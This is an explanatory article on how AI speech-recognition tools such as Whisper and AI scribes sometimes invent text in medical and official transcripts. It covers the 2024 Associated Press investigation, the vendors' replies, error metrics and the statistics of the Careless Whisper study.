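# Fabricated text in AI speech transcription of medical and official records

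## How recorded speech becomes a medical or official record

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. Doctors first used it for dictation and corrected the text themselves. A newer tool, the AI scribe, records a whole consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The industry also calls these tools "ambient AI" because the microphone stays on while people talk. Police forces, courts and social workers have begun to use similar software for interviews, hearings and home visits.

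All such software gets words wrong. Some of it also occasionally produces a fluent sentence that nobody in the room spoke. Researchers call this hallucination. A plainer name is fabricated text, meaning words in a transcript or note that correspond to nothing said in the recording. Most of the public evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2022. An invented sentence can do more harm in a medical record than in a film subtitle, because it can guide the treatment a patient gets years later from a doctor who never heard the conversation.

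### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has coughed for three weeks and takes one tablet a day for her blood pressure. A phone on the desk records the conversation. This original audio, called the source recording, contains the pauses, typing and corridor noise as well as the words. Everything produced later in the process derives from this recording, which is the only thing anyone can check it against.

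A speech recognition model then converts the audio into a transcript, the word-for-word text of what people said. This step can involve more than one model. Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) describes the system that Nabla, a French-American maker of AI scribes, used that year. Microsoft's live transcription service, Azure, supplied a provisional text, which appeared on the screen in grey. Once a segment was final, Nabla's own model, developed from Whisper, transcribed the same audio again, and the corrected version appeared in white. Nabla could choose between the two versions, or use its own model's output only where that model detected a medical term, so a single transcript could contain text from both companies' models.

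The transcript then goes to a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. The model drafts a note, listing the cough under history and the tablet under medications, and leaving out the small talk. This note, rather than the transcript, enters the patient's record. The model may drop a fabricated sentence as irrelevant. If it keeps the sentence, the doctor sees it reworded as ordinary clinical prose, without the odd surroundings that might have revealed the error in the transcript.

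By October 2024 Nabla had added an automatic check of the draft note. According to *How Nabla uses Whisper* (Nabla, 2024), the software splits each draft into single factual statements, and a language model looks for proof of each one in the transcript and in the patient information the system already holds. This check can catch statements that the note adds to the transcript, but it is much less able to catch a false sentence already in the transcript, because the model can treat that sentence as proof.

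The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and approves it. Nabla's product reminds users to do this before they export a note, and the company stresses that the person checking the note has just conducted the visit and remembers it clearly. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, told KFF Health News that doctors review the notes because the technology is imperfect. The approved note then goes into the electronic health record, the hospital's database of patient histories, under the clinician's name.

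The source recording is not always kept after the record is made. Garance Burke, a reporter at the Associated Press (AP), said in a PBS interview in January 2025 that some providers kept the audio so that they could check the text against it, but one company threw it away (Yang and Young, *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*).

### Whisper inside other companies' products

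OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, according to the model's public description page, OpenAI's *Whisper*. Engineers call the training "weakly supervised" because the pairs were of uneven quality. This training lets Whisper handle many languages, accents and subjects without further training. It can also translate speech.

Developers can send audio to an online service for transcription, or download the model and run it on their own machines. The download's open licence, Apache 2.0, lets companies alter the model and sell products that include it. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for AP in October 2024 that one recent version had been downloaded more than 4.2 million times in a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An engineer at Hugging Face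 told them that call centres and voice assistants used it. At the time, some versions of ChatGPT included it, and Oracle and Microsoft offered it to their cloud customers.

This is why it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a product uses Whisper. A hospital buys a scribe, the scribe's maker picks a speech model, and the product's name may not reveal which one. A consent form may list the companies that receive the recording, but that doesn't show which model transcribes it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told AP that she had refused to sign a consent form at her child's doctor because it allowed the health network to share the audio with vendors, including Microsoft Azure.

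Nabla had practical reasons for choosing Whisper. Its engineers compared it with services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Deepgram, using two tests. One used everyday sentences and measured the word error rate: substituted, deleted and inserted words, added up and divided by the number of words spoken. In English, Whisper came out at 11.4% and Microsoft's Azure at 12.1%, with Google and Amazon above 19%. The other test used sentences with medical terms in them, which Nabla's employees read aloud, and here Nabla defined a measure of its own:

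medical term error rate = 1 − (medical terms transcribed correctly ÷ medical terms spoken)

Whisper missed 26.7% of the English terms, and Azure missed 21.9%. The engineers then trained Whisper further (fine-tuning) on about 1,300 hours of French and English audio. Its miss rate fell to 19.6% for English terms and from 27.2% to 13.4% for French terms.

These are real gains, and they explain why a small company would start from Whisper rather than from scratch, but they reveal little about fabricated text. Nabla's medical measure compares the number of terms transcribed correctly with the number spoken. An invented drug name changes neither number, so a model could score perfectly and still write down medicines that nobody had mentioned. The word error rate counts invented words as insertions, but it combines them with every other kind of mistake.

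### The Associated Press investigation of October 2024

The wider public learned of the problem on 26 October 2024, when AP published the investigation by Burke and Schellmann. More than a dozen software engineers, developers and academic researchers told the two reporters that Whisper was prone to making up passages of text, sometimes whole sentences. Some of the invented text contained racial remarks, violent language or imaginary medical treatments. Several developers reported how often they had found fabricated text in their own work, the highest figure being nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. Engineers and researchers said they had never seen another transcription tool make up as much text.

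In the most widely repeated example, Whisper produced the name of a medication that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics". AP lists the phrase, which did not come from a hospital's files, among examples from the work of Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia. They had examined thousands of short clips from TalkBank, a repository of research recordings.

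By then, Nabla's Whisper-based tool had more than 30,000 clinicians as users. Its customers included 40 health systems, among them Children's Hospital Los Angeles and Minnesota's Mankato Clinic. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, said that the company had fine-tuned the model on medical language and that the tool erased the original audio for data safety.

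OpenAI's online documentation had recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where inaccuracy could lead to seriously flawed outcomes. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told AP that hospitals needed a higher standard because transcription errors there could have grave consequences.

The investigation's findings are serious but narrower than many readers thought. It documented that Whisper fabricates text and that a tool derived from Whisper was in use on a very large scale, but it did not identify a fabricated sentence in a named patient's record. Burke and Schellmann acknowledged that the confidentiality of medical visits makes the effect on patients hard to know. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, AP's partner on the story, had also partly supported the academic study of Whisper. AP disclosed this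 and its own licensing agreement with OpenAI.

### The replies of OpenAI and Nabla

An OpenAI spokesperson told AP that the company continually studies how to reduce hallucinations, appreciated the researchers' findings and takes feedback into account when updating its models. Three months later, OpenAI gave PBS a more exact statement, which Yang and Young published. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using Whisper for certain high-stakes decisions, while the document accompanying the downloadable model advises against using it in high-risk domains.

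OpenAI's policies contained a prohibition, and those who download the model were given advice. A company that runs its own altered copy of Whisper is subject mainly to the advice. Microsoft uses milder wording still on its catalogue page for the model, *openai-whisper-large*, updated in April 2025, where it recommends "caution" in high-risk domains. Note-taking seems to fall within these warnings, because doctors base decisions on notes, often about visits they did not attend. A scribe vendor could argue that the warnings don't apply because the doctor makes the decisions and the software only writes things down, but that argument seems weak for the same reason.

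Nabla replied on 28 October that its model was "based on Whisper" but contained many improvements to suppress hallucinations. It said it had spent three years and $5 million on these improvements, and had collected and annotated 7,000 hours of audio from medical visits. It argued that storing all recordings by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, so it kept audio only when a clinician opted in, the employer's policy allowed it and the patient consented. Nabla also said that nearly 10,000 physicians had sent feedback and had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. This feedback is reassuring only to the extent that physicians notice fabricated text when they read it.

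Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported a test of its own model in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*. The company ran the model on the 187 clips for which Whisper had fabricated text in Koenecke and Sloane's study. Reviewers compared the results with the correct transcripts in three passes and found no hallucinations.

The result supports Nabla's claim that its model no longer behaved like the original Whisper on those recordings, but it cannot show that the model never fabricates text. The clips were in the test because a different model had failed on them, and Nabla's model may fail on other recordings. A fairer test would have used a new sample of consultations and outside reviewers. Nabla said it was working to publish the experiment's code.

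### AI scribes in 2026

The deployment figures in the AP story, the download count and the list of products containing Whisper all date from October 2024. In July 2026, Nabla (2026) reported a volume of 40 million patient encounters a year, nearly nine times the yearly average implied by its October 2024 figures. All the numbers below come from Nabla or from AP's reporting on it.

| Date | Source | Organisations | Clinicians | Patient visits |
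|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2024 | Burke and Schellmann | 40 health systems | over 30,000 | about 7 million in total |
| 28 October 2024 | Nabla | over 85 healthcare organisations | over 45,000 | 9 million in 24 months |
| 21 July 2026 | Nabla | more than 190 healthcare organisations | 100,000 | 40 million a year |

It is unclear which speech model Nabla now uses for this work. Its most recent technical announcement, from 28 July 2026, is about a dictation app for Mac computers. Nabla (2026) reports that it rebuilt its speech software, from voice activation to medical post-processing, to run entirely on the user's own machine, but does not name a base model. Nabla may still use a descendant of Whisper or may have replaced it, so findings about the Whisper of 2023 and 2024 may not apply to its current product.

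Nabla is only one of many suppliers. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by two researchers at Emory University, counted adoption among American hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records. By June 2025, 1,744 of these 2,784 hospitals (62.6%) had adopted an ambient AI tool. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80% of the installations. The count may overstate use because it includes hospitals whose parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one, even if some sites had not yet received it. The product counts do not show which speech models the tools use. For 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a survey in which 68% of health systems had adopted AI for clinical note-taking.

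Individual doctors use the tools less than these figures suggest. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers awareness as well as use, and AI of every kind. Doximity, a professional network, surveyed 3,151 physicians and found that 29% used AI for voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*.

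Clinicians document many visits without AI even when everyone in their clinic has access to it. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a January 2025 launch that gave ambient scribe software to more than 2,400 clinicians at once. By the end of March, 1,223 of them had tried it, and 20.1% of visit notes involved it.

Outside the United States, the best available numbers come from vendors. Heidi, whose AI scribe is used in more than 190 countries, claims about 2.7 million patient interactions a week. In May 2026 it surveyed 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries. Heidi's *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (2026) reports that 83% were using AI without employer guidance, a formal policy or a recommended tool. Heidi sells scribes, so it has an interest in showing that they are widely used, but it has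 little to gain from exaggerating how few of its customers work under any rules.

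## How fabricated text differs from other transcription errors

Researchers agree that fabricated text matches nothing said in the recording, but their exact definitions differ. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) defines a hallucination as fluent, coherent text that has no connection in meaning with what the speaker said. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a test based on sound. Ten paid annotators listened to recordings of company earnings calls and marked any words with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". By that test, even a single "okay" counts as a hallucination if nobody said it.

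The sound test suits medical and official records better, because anyone with the recording can apply it by listening. It also separates fabrication from falsehood. If a patient wrongly says she is allergic to penicillin, a transcript containing that claim is accurate. If the software adds an allergy she has but never mentioned, the added words are fabricated even though they are true. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* when they compare speech recognition with chatbots, noting that a transcript has to match the audio, whatever the facts are.

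### Mishearings, omissions, loops and wrong speakers

A mishearing replaces a word the speaker said with a wrong one, usually one that sounds similar. In an example from Frieske and Shi, a model wrote "millimeter roughly" as "miller made her roughly". In their example of a hallucination, the speaker says that Captain Lake did not look like a London dandy, and the model writes several lines about people called Annabel and Aunt Rachel.

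An omission leaves out something the speaker said, which is the reverse of a fabrication. In a loop, the software repeats a word or phrase many times, as when a model transcribed "indeed ah" as "indeed" followed by a long string of "ay".

Loops and fluent inventions may have partly different causes. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two speech recognition models other than Whisper. They bypassed the last stage of the encoder, which converts sound into a form the rest of the model can turn into text. The output changed on nearly every recording, but it was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs assessed contained fluent fabrication. They concluded that a model must lose its connection to the audio before it fabricates text, but that this loss is not the complete cause.

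Software can also attribute real speech to the wrong person. Engineers call working out who said what "diarization", and Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* describes Whisper as notoriously bad at it. Suppose a doctor mentions that her father died of a heart attack at fifty, and the transcript attributes the remark to the patient. Every word matches the recording, so nothing is fabricated, but the doctor's family history of heart disease may now be in the patient's note.

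The line between a bad mishearing and a fabrication is less clear. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a model transcribed "probably I had asthma", from a medical recording, as "What about Erasmus?" Human reviewers called this a hallucination, but an annotator who went by sound might call at least part of it a mishearing, because "Erasmus" sounds similar to "asthma". The two errors can also share a cause. *MondegreensEval*, a benchmark of 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly alike but differ in meaning, measures how often a model's learned language patterns override unclear audio. The benchmark treats this as separate from hallucination, but the same patterns help a model write a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

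### How word error rate works

To work out the word error rate, which Nabla used to compare speech models, software lines the transcript up against a correct version, called the reference, and counts the changes that separate the two:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken × 100%

A substitution is a wrong word in place of a spoken one, a deletion is a missing spoken word, and an insertion is an extra word. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a clip in which these errors can be counted. The speaker says six words, "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed them as "Take the bread and add butter", then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

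Whisper put "Take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut", which makes two substitutions. The sentence about the mixing bowl makes nine insertions, and there are no deletions:

(2 + 0 + 9) ÷ 6 = 11 ÷ 6 ≈ 183%

Without the invented sentence, the score would have been 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words, whereas it cannot replace or drop more words than the speaker said.

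On such a short clip, the invention is obvious from the score. In a transcript of 9,000 words, about an hour of talk, the same nine insertions add 0.1 percentage points (9 ÷ 9,000). If that transcript had 450 ordinary errors, its error rate would rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, and a hospital comparing two products would treat those scores as equal.

Experiments confirm that a low word error rate is weak evidence against fabrication. Frieske and Shi trained several models to be prone to hallucination by pairing some of the training audio with the wrong text. One had a word error rate of 6.99% on clearly read speech, slightly lower than the 7.27% of their normally trained model. Barański and colleagues found fabricated words in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one error for every sixteen words spoken.

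### Why readers can repair some errors and not others

Koenecke and colleagues contrast invented sentences with the phrase "orchestra violence". A reader who says it aloud can work out that the speaker meant "orchestra violins", because the wrong word sounds like the right one and the rest of the sentence narrows the choice.

An invented sentence does not correspond to anything that was said, so the right correction is to delete it rather than try to recover the original words. A reader without the recording cannot tell that it was invented. The parts of Whisper's transcripts that did follow the audio were often highly accurate, which gives readers good reason to trust the invented parts too.

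A reader's chance of repairing an error depends on whether the text looks wrong, and mishearings look wrong more often than fabrications do, though there are exceptions of both kinds. Koudounas and colleagues found that a model had written "I feel pain in my neck" for "I feel pain in my knee", and 335 cc for a volume of 35 cc. Both mishearings read perfectly well. Some fabrications, however, are obvious. Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to one speaker's account of Cinderella, and few doctors would believe that a patient ended a consultation with that line.

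### A loop, a change of language and a missing "null"

Another speaker in *Careless Whisper* described Cinderella arriving at the ball in the prettiest of dresses. Whisper transcribed the sentence, then added "And she's wearing a pretty dress" and the start of the same sentence again. These words are fabricated by the sound test, because nobody said them, but they preserve the meaning and wouldn't mislead a reader about the story.

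Researchers count such loops in different ways. Atwany and colleagues class them as errors other than hallucination. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies newer speech systems built around large language models, counts a sustained loop as a hallucination if the audio does not support it. Barański and colleagues label loops of a phrase the speaker said at least once separately from loops of a phrase the model invented. Their distinction is the most useful for a medical record, because only an invented phrase introduces a new claim about the patient. Because of these differences, two studies could report different rates of fabrication for identical transcripts.

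Text in the wrong language is harder to classify because it may be accurate or fabricated. Koenecke and colleagues set Whisper to English, but it sometimes wrote in other languages. In one case it produced Ukrainian text that accurately transcribed the speech. In another it fabricated Chinese text, repeating a phrase and ending with the words for "thanks for watching". The researchers left all such cases out of their count because checking them would have taken additional resources.

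Translation falls between these two. Kuang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a system translates part of a mixed Chinese and English sentence into the other language, even if the meaning is preserved. It is also a hallucination under the sound test, since a translated word rarely sounds like the original, but not under Frieske and Shi's test of meaning. In a medical record, a correct but unrequested translation seems closer to a formatting error than to an invention, but someone who knows both languages still has to check that it is correct.

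In the most serious of these cases, an AI scribe left out a word rather than inventing one. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that a patient in England received a false diagnosis of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies conditions including multiple sclerosis, after the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". The case comes from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, which looked into AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

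This error was the omission of a single word, which adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the word error rate of a 9,000-word transcript. Kuang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because they count a deletion as one only if it removes most of what the speaker said. Yet because of it, the patient's record listed a disease that the test had not found. A buyer who asked a vendor only about fabricated text would not learn about errors like this, which can harm a patient just as much.

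The Next Web also does not report whether the speech recognition model left the word out of the transcript or the language model dropped it while drafting the note. One of the article's examples meets the definition of fabricated text. A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This contradicts the article's conclusion that the errors Healthwatch collected involved no hallucinated facts, only real sentences that came out slightly wrong.

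### Measures that score fabrication separately

Fabrication is easiest to measure on recordings in which nobody speaks. Word error rate is undefined there because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero, but any text a model produces must be invented. *AURA* (2026) therefore reports the share of non-speech clips for which a model writes something. Models sometimes output only a stray punctuation mark, so the paper gives one figure that counts these outputs and one that ignores them. The measure is hard to dispute, but it does not cover sentences that a model adds in the middle of a conversation.

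For recordings with speech, *Grounded in Sound* (2026) counts insertions separately. The insertion rate rose steadily as the audio became harder, and was highest for meetings recorded by a distant microphone. Counting insertions separately is an easy improvement on word error rate, but it can miss a complete fabrication. In one of Atwany and colleagues' examples, the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper wrote "Thank you." Because two words replaced three, this counts as two substitutions, one deletion and no insertions.

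Atwany and colleagues avoid this problem by judging whole clips. They gave the correct text and the model's output to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and had it decide whether each clip contained a hallucination. The share of clips that do is the hallucination error rate. Their results for up to 1,000 clips from each collection show how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Recordings | Speech model | Word error rate | Hallucination error rate |
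|---|---|---|---|
| Mock medical consultations | Whisper large-v3 | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Legal speech | Whisper large-v3 | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Air traffic control simulations | Whisper large-v3 | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Mock medical consultations | wav2vec2 | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| Mock medical consultations | Qwen2-Audio | 25.5% | 22.8% |

Whisper made about as many word errors on legal speech as on medical consultations, but more than three times as many of the legal clips contained a hallucination. On the consultations, Qwen2-Audio had roughly half the word error rate of wav2vec2 but a much higher hallucination rate, so a hospital choosing between them by word error rate would pick Qwen2-Audio, the one that hallucinated more. Word error rate can also overstate errors. On air traffic speech, it is inflated because models wrote numbers such as "23" where the reference had "two three".

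These rates are approximate. GPT-4o mini's instructions also counted significant changes of meaning as hallucinations, so the 4.5% for medical consultations may include some mishearings and omissions. "Null demyelination" would probably have counted as a hallucination. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 71% of a difficult sample, and one of them agreed with GPT-4o mini on 60%. The name is also confusing, because *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) reports a "Hallucination Error Rate" calculated from words rather than clips. The paper warns that dividing by the length of the reference can inflate this rate, which is also how the 183% in the bread example arises.

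Koudounas and colleagues replace the single score with four, which cover added or changed words, sound, grammar and meaning. The score for words, which they call lexical fabrication, gives insertions the greatest weight because they have the least basis in the audio:

lexical fabrication = 0.5 × insertions + 0.3 × substitutions + 0.2 × deletions

Each quantity is a share of the total word count. Whisper large-v3 and Canary, a model from Nvidia, had almost the same average word error rate (14.20% and 14.26%), but Whisper had a worse lexical fabrication score (6.74 against 5.43). Mishearings and omissions also raise this score, so it does not measure fabrication alone.

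Their meaning score, where higher is worse, is more useful than word error rate for cases like the missing "null". When a model turned "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck", the word error rate was only about 16%, but the meaning score was 60.79. When it wrote "light headed" for "lightheaded", the word error rate was 67% and the meaning score only 8.51.

These calculations all need a correct reference transcript, and even professional ones contain mistakes. Barański and colleagues' annotators often found errors in the references that came with the earnings calls, so an arbitrator checked every one against the audio. The team then tested how well automatic measures could separate transcripts with marked hallucinations from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Most measures, including word error rate, scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Two common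 rules of thumb, which flag unusually long or unnatural text, scored 0.62 at best because many fabrications were short and fluent.

Another approach is to grade errors by their consequences, whatever their type. *WER is Unaware* (2025) had annotators compare a patient's words with the software's transcript and decide whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They gave 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for one with significant impact. On that scale, an invented "okay" would normally score 0, and the missing "null" would score 2.

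## How often Whisper invented text, and what it wrote

The best-known count of Whisper's fabricated text comes from *Careless Whisper*, the 2024 study behind several of the examples above. In spring 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent 13,140 clips of speech, each about ten seconds long, to OpenAI's online transcription service and found fabricated text in the transcripts of 187 clips, or 1.4%. Developers who spoke to AP reported much higher rates of a half, eight in ten and nearly all. These figures conflict much less than they seem to, because the study counted short clips and the developers were mostly describing whole transcripts.

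### 13,140 clips, transcribed twice

The clips came from AphasiaBank, part of the TalkBank repository. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows a brain injury, often a stroke, and makes it harder to express oneself in speech. AphasiaBank holds interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Interviewers ask everyone to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe a series of pictures, and human transcribers write down the answers. Koenecke and colleagues took nearly 40 hours of English from 437 speakers in the United States. TalkBank licenses the files for research only, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Whisper on them.

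The researchers cut the interviews into clips of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. People with aphasia spoke more slowly. Their clips averaged 12 words in 15.5 seconds, compared with 16 words in 7.8 seconds for the control group.

To find fabricated text, the team ran every clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They set the language to English and kept the other default settings, which should make the output as consistent as possible. When Whisper fabricated text, it usually wrote something different in each run. For the clip about bread and peanut butter, it added the sentence about softened butter in the first run and an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash in the second. The words that followed the audio were identical in both runs.

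A program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and for which Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers checked these clips by hand and confirmed that Whisper had invented text for 187 of them.

The 187 clips produced 312 faulty transcripts across the two runs, so 125 clips failed both times and 62 failed once. The 1.4% figure is the share of clips that failed at least once in two attempts. For someone who transcribes a recording only once, the better estimate is 1.2% (312 of 26,280 transcripts).

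The overlap also shows that something about particular clips triggers the invented text. If the failures were random, only about two clips would have failed in both runs. The affected clips were fairly consistent between runs, even though the words Whisper invented varied.

Both percentages are probably too low. The researchers point out that their comparison misses any fabrication that Whisper repeated word for word, and they did not count text in other languages. Their program also looked only for transcripts longer than the speech, so it could miss invented words that replace real ones.

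### What the invented sentences contained

Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 faulty transcripts by the harm that the invented text could do:

| Group | Share of faulty transcripts | What it covers | Example of added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Physical violence, sexual innuendo, stereotypes about groups of people | "he killed a number of people", after a remark about a boy taking an umbrella |
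| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Invented names, places, relationships and states of health | "That's my daughter", after a sentence about a girl phoning her father |
| False authority | 8% | The language of video presenters, thanks to viewers, website links | "For more information, visit www.FEMA.gov", after a story about a ball breaking a window |

Of the faulty transcripts, 38% contained at least one of these harms, which is about 0.45% of all the transcripts, or one in 220. The other 62% included loops and other surplus text that might confuse a reader but made no damaging claim about anyone.

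Plausible inventions are probably more dangerous to a medical record than the violent sentences that attracted the most attention, because they are harder to notice. A doctor who read "terror knife", a phrase from the umbrella passage, in a note about a cough would know that something had gone wrong, but would have no such reason to suspect "That's my daughter". Clinical notes normally include names, relatives and illnesses, so invented ones would fit in. In another clip, a man recalled insisting to his wife that there was nothing wrong with him. Whisper added "you got quite a handicap" and a question about what kind of handicap a woman had.

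The 38% figure measures potential harm, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of what each invented sentence could do in a court transcript or a patient's file. Most of these speakers were retelling stories or describing pictures for research, where an error such as an invented uncle in Cinderella does no harm. A reader of Language Log was therefore partly right to doubt that every inaccurate association amounts to an explicit harm.

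### How much pauses and aphasia mattered

Whisper fabricated text in 92 clips from speakers with aphasia (1.7%) and 95 clips from the control group (1.2%). If Whisper were equally likely to fabricate text for both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. The gap remained among speakers of similar age, gender, race and education, with rates of 1.82% for those with aphasia and 1.16% for the control group.

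The researchers suspected that pauses led to the invented text, because during a pause the software has only background noise to transcribe. They measured pauses with voice activity detection, a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. The non-vocal share of a clip is the percentage of its length in which the program detects no speech or only very faint speech. It averaged 41% for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group.

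Clips that led to fabricated text had a non-vocal share of 29% on average, against 26% for the rest. Most of that small gap exists because speakers with aphasia, who pause more, supplied about half of the failing clips but only 41% of all the clips. Within each group, the difference nearly disappears:

| Speakers | Clips with fabricated text | Clips without |
|---|---|---|
| With aphasia | 42.4% non-vocal | 40.6% non-vocal |
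| Control group | 16.2% non-vocal | 15.4% non-vocal |

A difference of 1.8 percentage points is about 0.3 seconds in a typical clip from a speaker with aphasia, too small to predict which clips would fail.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. They used the 10,830 clips for which they had the speakers' personal details. Each coefficient converts into a multiplier for the odds:

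odds multiplier = e^(coefficient × change in the characteristic)

| Characteristic | Coefficient (standard error) | Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vocal share | 0.951 (0.438) | 10 percentage points more | 1.10 |
| Words spoken | 0.056 (0.011) | 10 more words | 1.75 |
| Aphasia | 0.368 (0.204) | Speaker has aphasia | 1.44 |

When an event is this rare, odds and risk are almost the same, so an extra ten percentage points of pause would raise a risk of 1.2% to about 1.3%, while ten more words would raise it to about 2.1%. The estimate for pauses is imprecise. Within its 95% margin, ten more points of pause could raise the odds by anywhere from 1% to 20%. The coefficient for aphasia falls just short of statistical significance.

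The appendix further weakens the case for pauses. When the researchers restricted the regression to matched sets of clips, the effect of the non-vocal share was no longer statistically significant, and in one set it reversed direction. Pauses measured in seconds gave more consistent results, with each additional second associated with 5% to 7% higher odds of invented text. But longer clips tend to contain longer pauses, so this measure may partly reflect clip length.

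Pauses also can't explain the whole difference between the groups. The researchers matched 2,352 clips on speaking pace, non-vocal share and the speakers' backgrounds, and Whisper still invented text more often in clips from speakers with aphasia. The paper reports rates of 0.02% and 0.006%, which would be less than one clip in each group, so the intended figures are presumably 2% and 0.6%.

The data therefore support only a weak link between pauses and fabricated text. The next section describes experiments that test this link more directly by giving Whisper recordings with no speech.

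### The retest of December 2023

On 11 December 2023, the researchers reran Whisper on the 187 clips that had led to fabricated text. Only 12 did so again, nine from speakers with aphasia and three from the control group. The researchers attribute the improvement to updates that OpenAI made in late November.

The 187 clips failed in 83% of runs in the spring (312 of 374) and in 6% in December. Some would have passed a third attempt by luck, since the researchers had selected them for failing at least once, but luck cannot explain a drop this large.

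The team also reran 250 clips from the original collection, 212 of them from speakers with aphasia, to check whether the updates had introduced new errors. They found one, in which the speaker said little more than two names and Whisper added a question about why friends would pair people up to "go see Dorothy Maxwell".

One failure in 250 is 0.4%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2.2%. Combining the old failures with the new one suggests that Whisper fabricated text for roughly 0.5% of clips in December, with a similarly wide margin of error. The retest is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed most of the known failures, but it doesn't show how far the overall rate fell. A company running an older copy of Whisper on its own machines would not have benefited from a change to OpenAI's online service.

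### Five other services on the same clips

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 clips through speech recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They tested Google's standard service in April 2023, its newer Chirp model in December, and the other companies' services in January 2024. None produced comparable fabricated text. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time.

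The test cannot support such a broad conclusion, because it included only clips that Whisper had failed on. Other systems would probably do better on those clips even if they failed just as often on different ones. Nabla's test of its own model has the same weakness.

A fair comparison would run every service on all 13,140 clips and check each service's transcripts for invented text. Google's standard service transcribed all the clips, but the paper reports its results only for the 187 clips.

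The 187 clips are also too few to rule out a failure rate higher than Whisper's. Even if they had been an ordinary sample, finding no failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%. The result does show that other software could transcribe these recordings without inventing anything, so the audio did not make fabrication unavoidable.

Later tests found that other companies' models also fabricate text. Barański and colleagues tested models on clips of earnings calls. Three Nvidia models fabricated text for 30% to 34% of the clips, compared with 24% for Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Atwany and colleagues found that the larger of two SeamlessM4T models from Meta fabricated text for 27% of clips from mock medical consultations. Neither study covered the five commercial services, which may fabricate text less often.

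### From a ten-second clip to a whole consultation

A doctor or patient needs to know about a whole consultation. Suppose each clip has a probability p of leading to fabricated text, and that one clip's failure makes no difference to the next. The chance of at least one fabrication in a recording of n clips is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fifteen-minute consultation can be divided into 90 ten-second clips. If each clip independently had a 1.4% chance of containing a fabrication, the chance of at least one in the consultation would be 1 − 0.986^90, or 72%. At the single-run rate of 1.2%, it would be 66%. On the same assumptions, about 13% of consultations would contain an invented name, place, relationship or state of health.

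The linguist Mark Liberman made a similar calculation on Language Log. He found that at a fabrication rate of 1%, an interview of 100 clips would have only a 37% chance of containing no fabricated text. For speakers with aphasia, he put the chance at 15%, but he mistakenly used 0.019 as the fabrication rate. In the paper, that number is the p-value from a test of the difference between the groups. The actual rate of 1.7% gives a chance of 18%.

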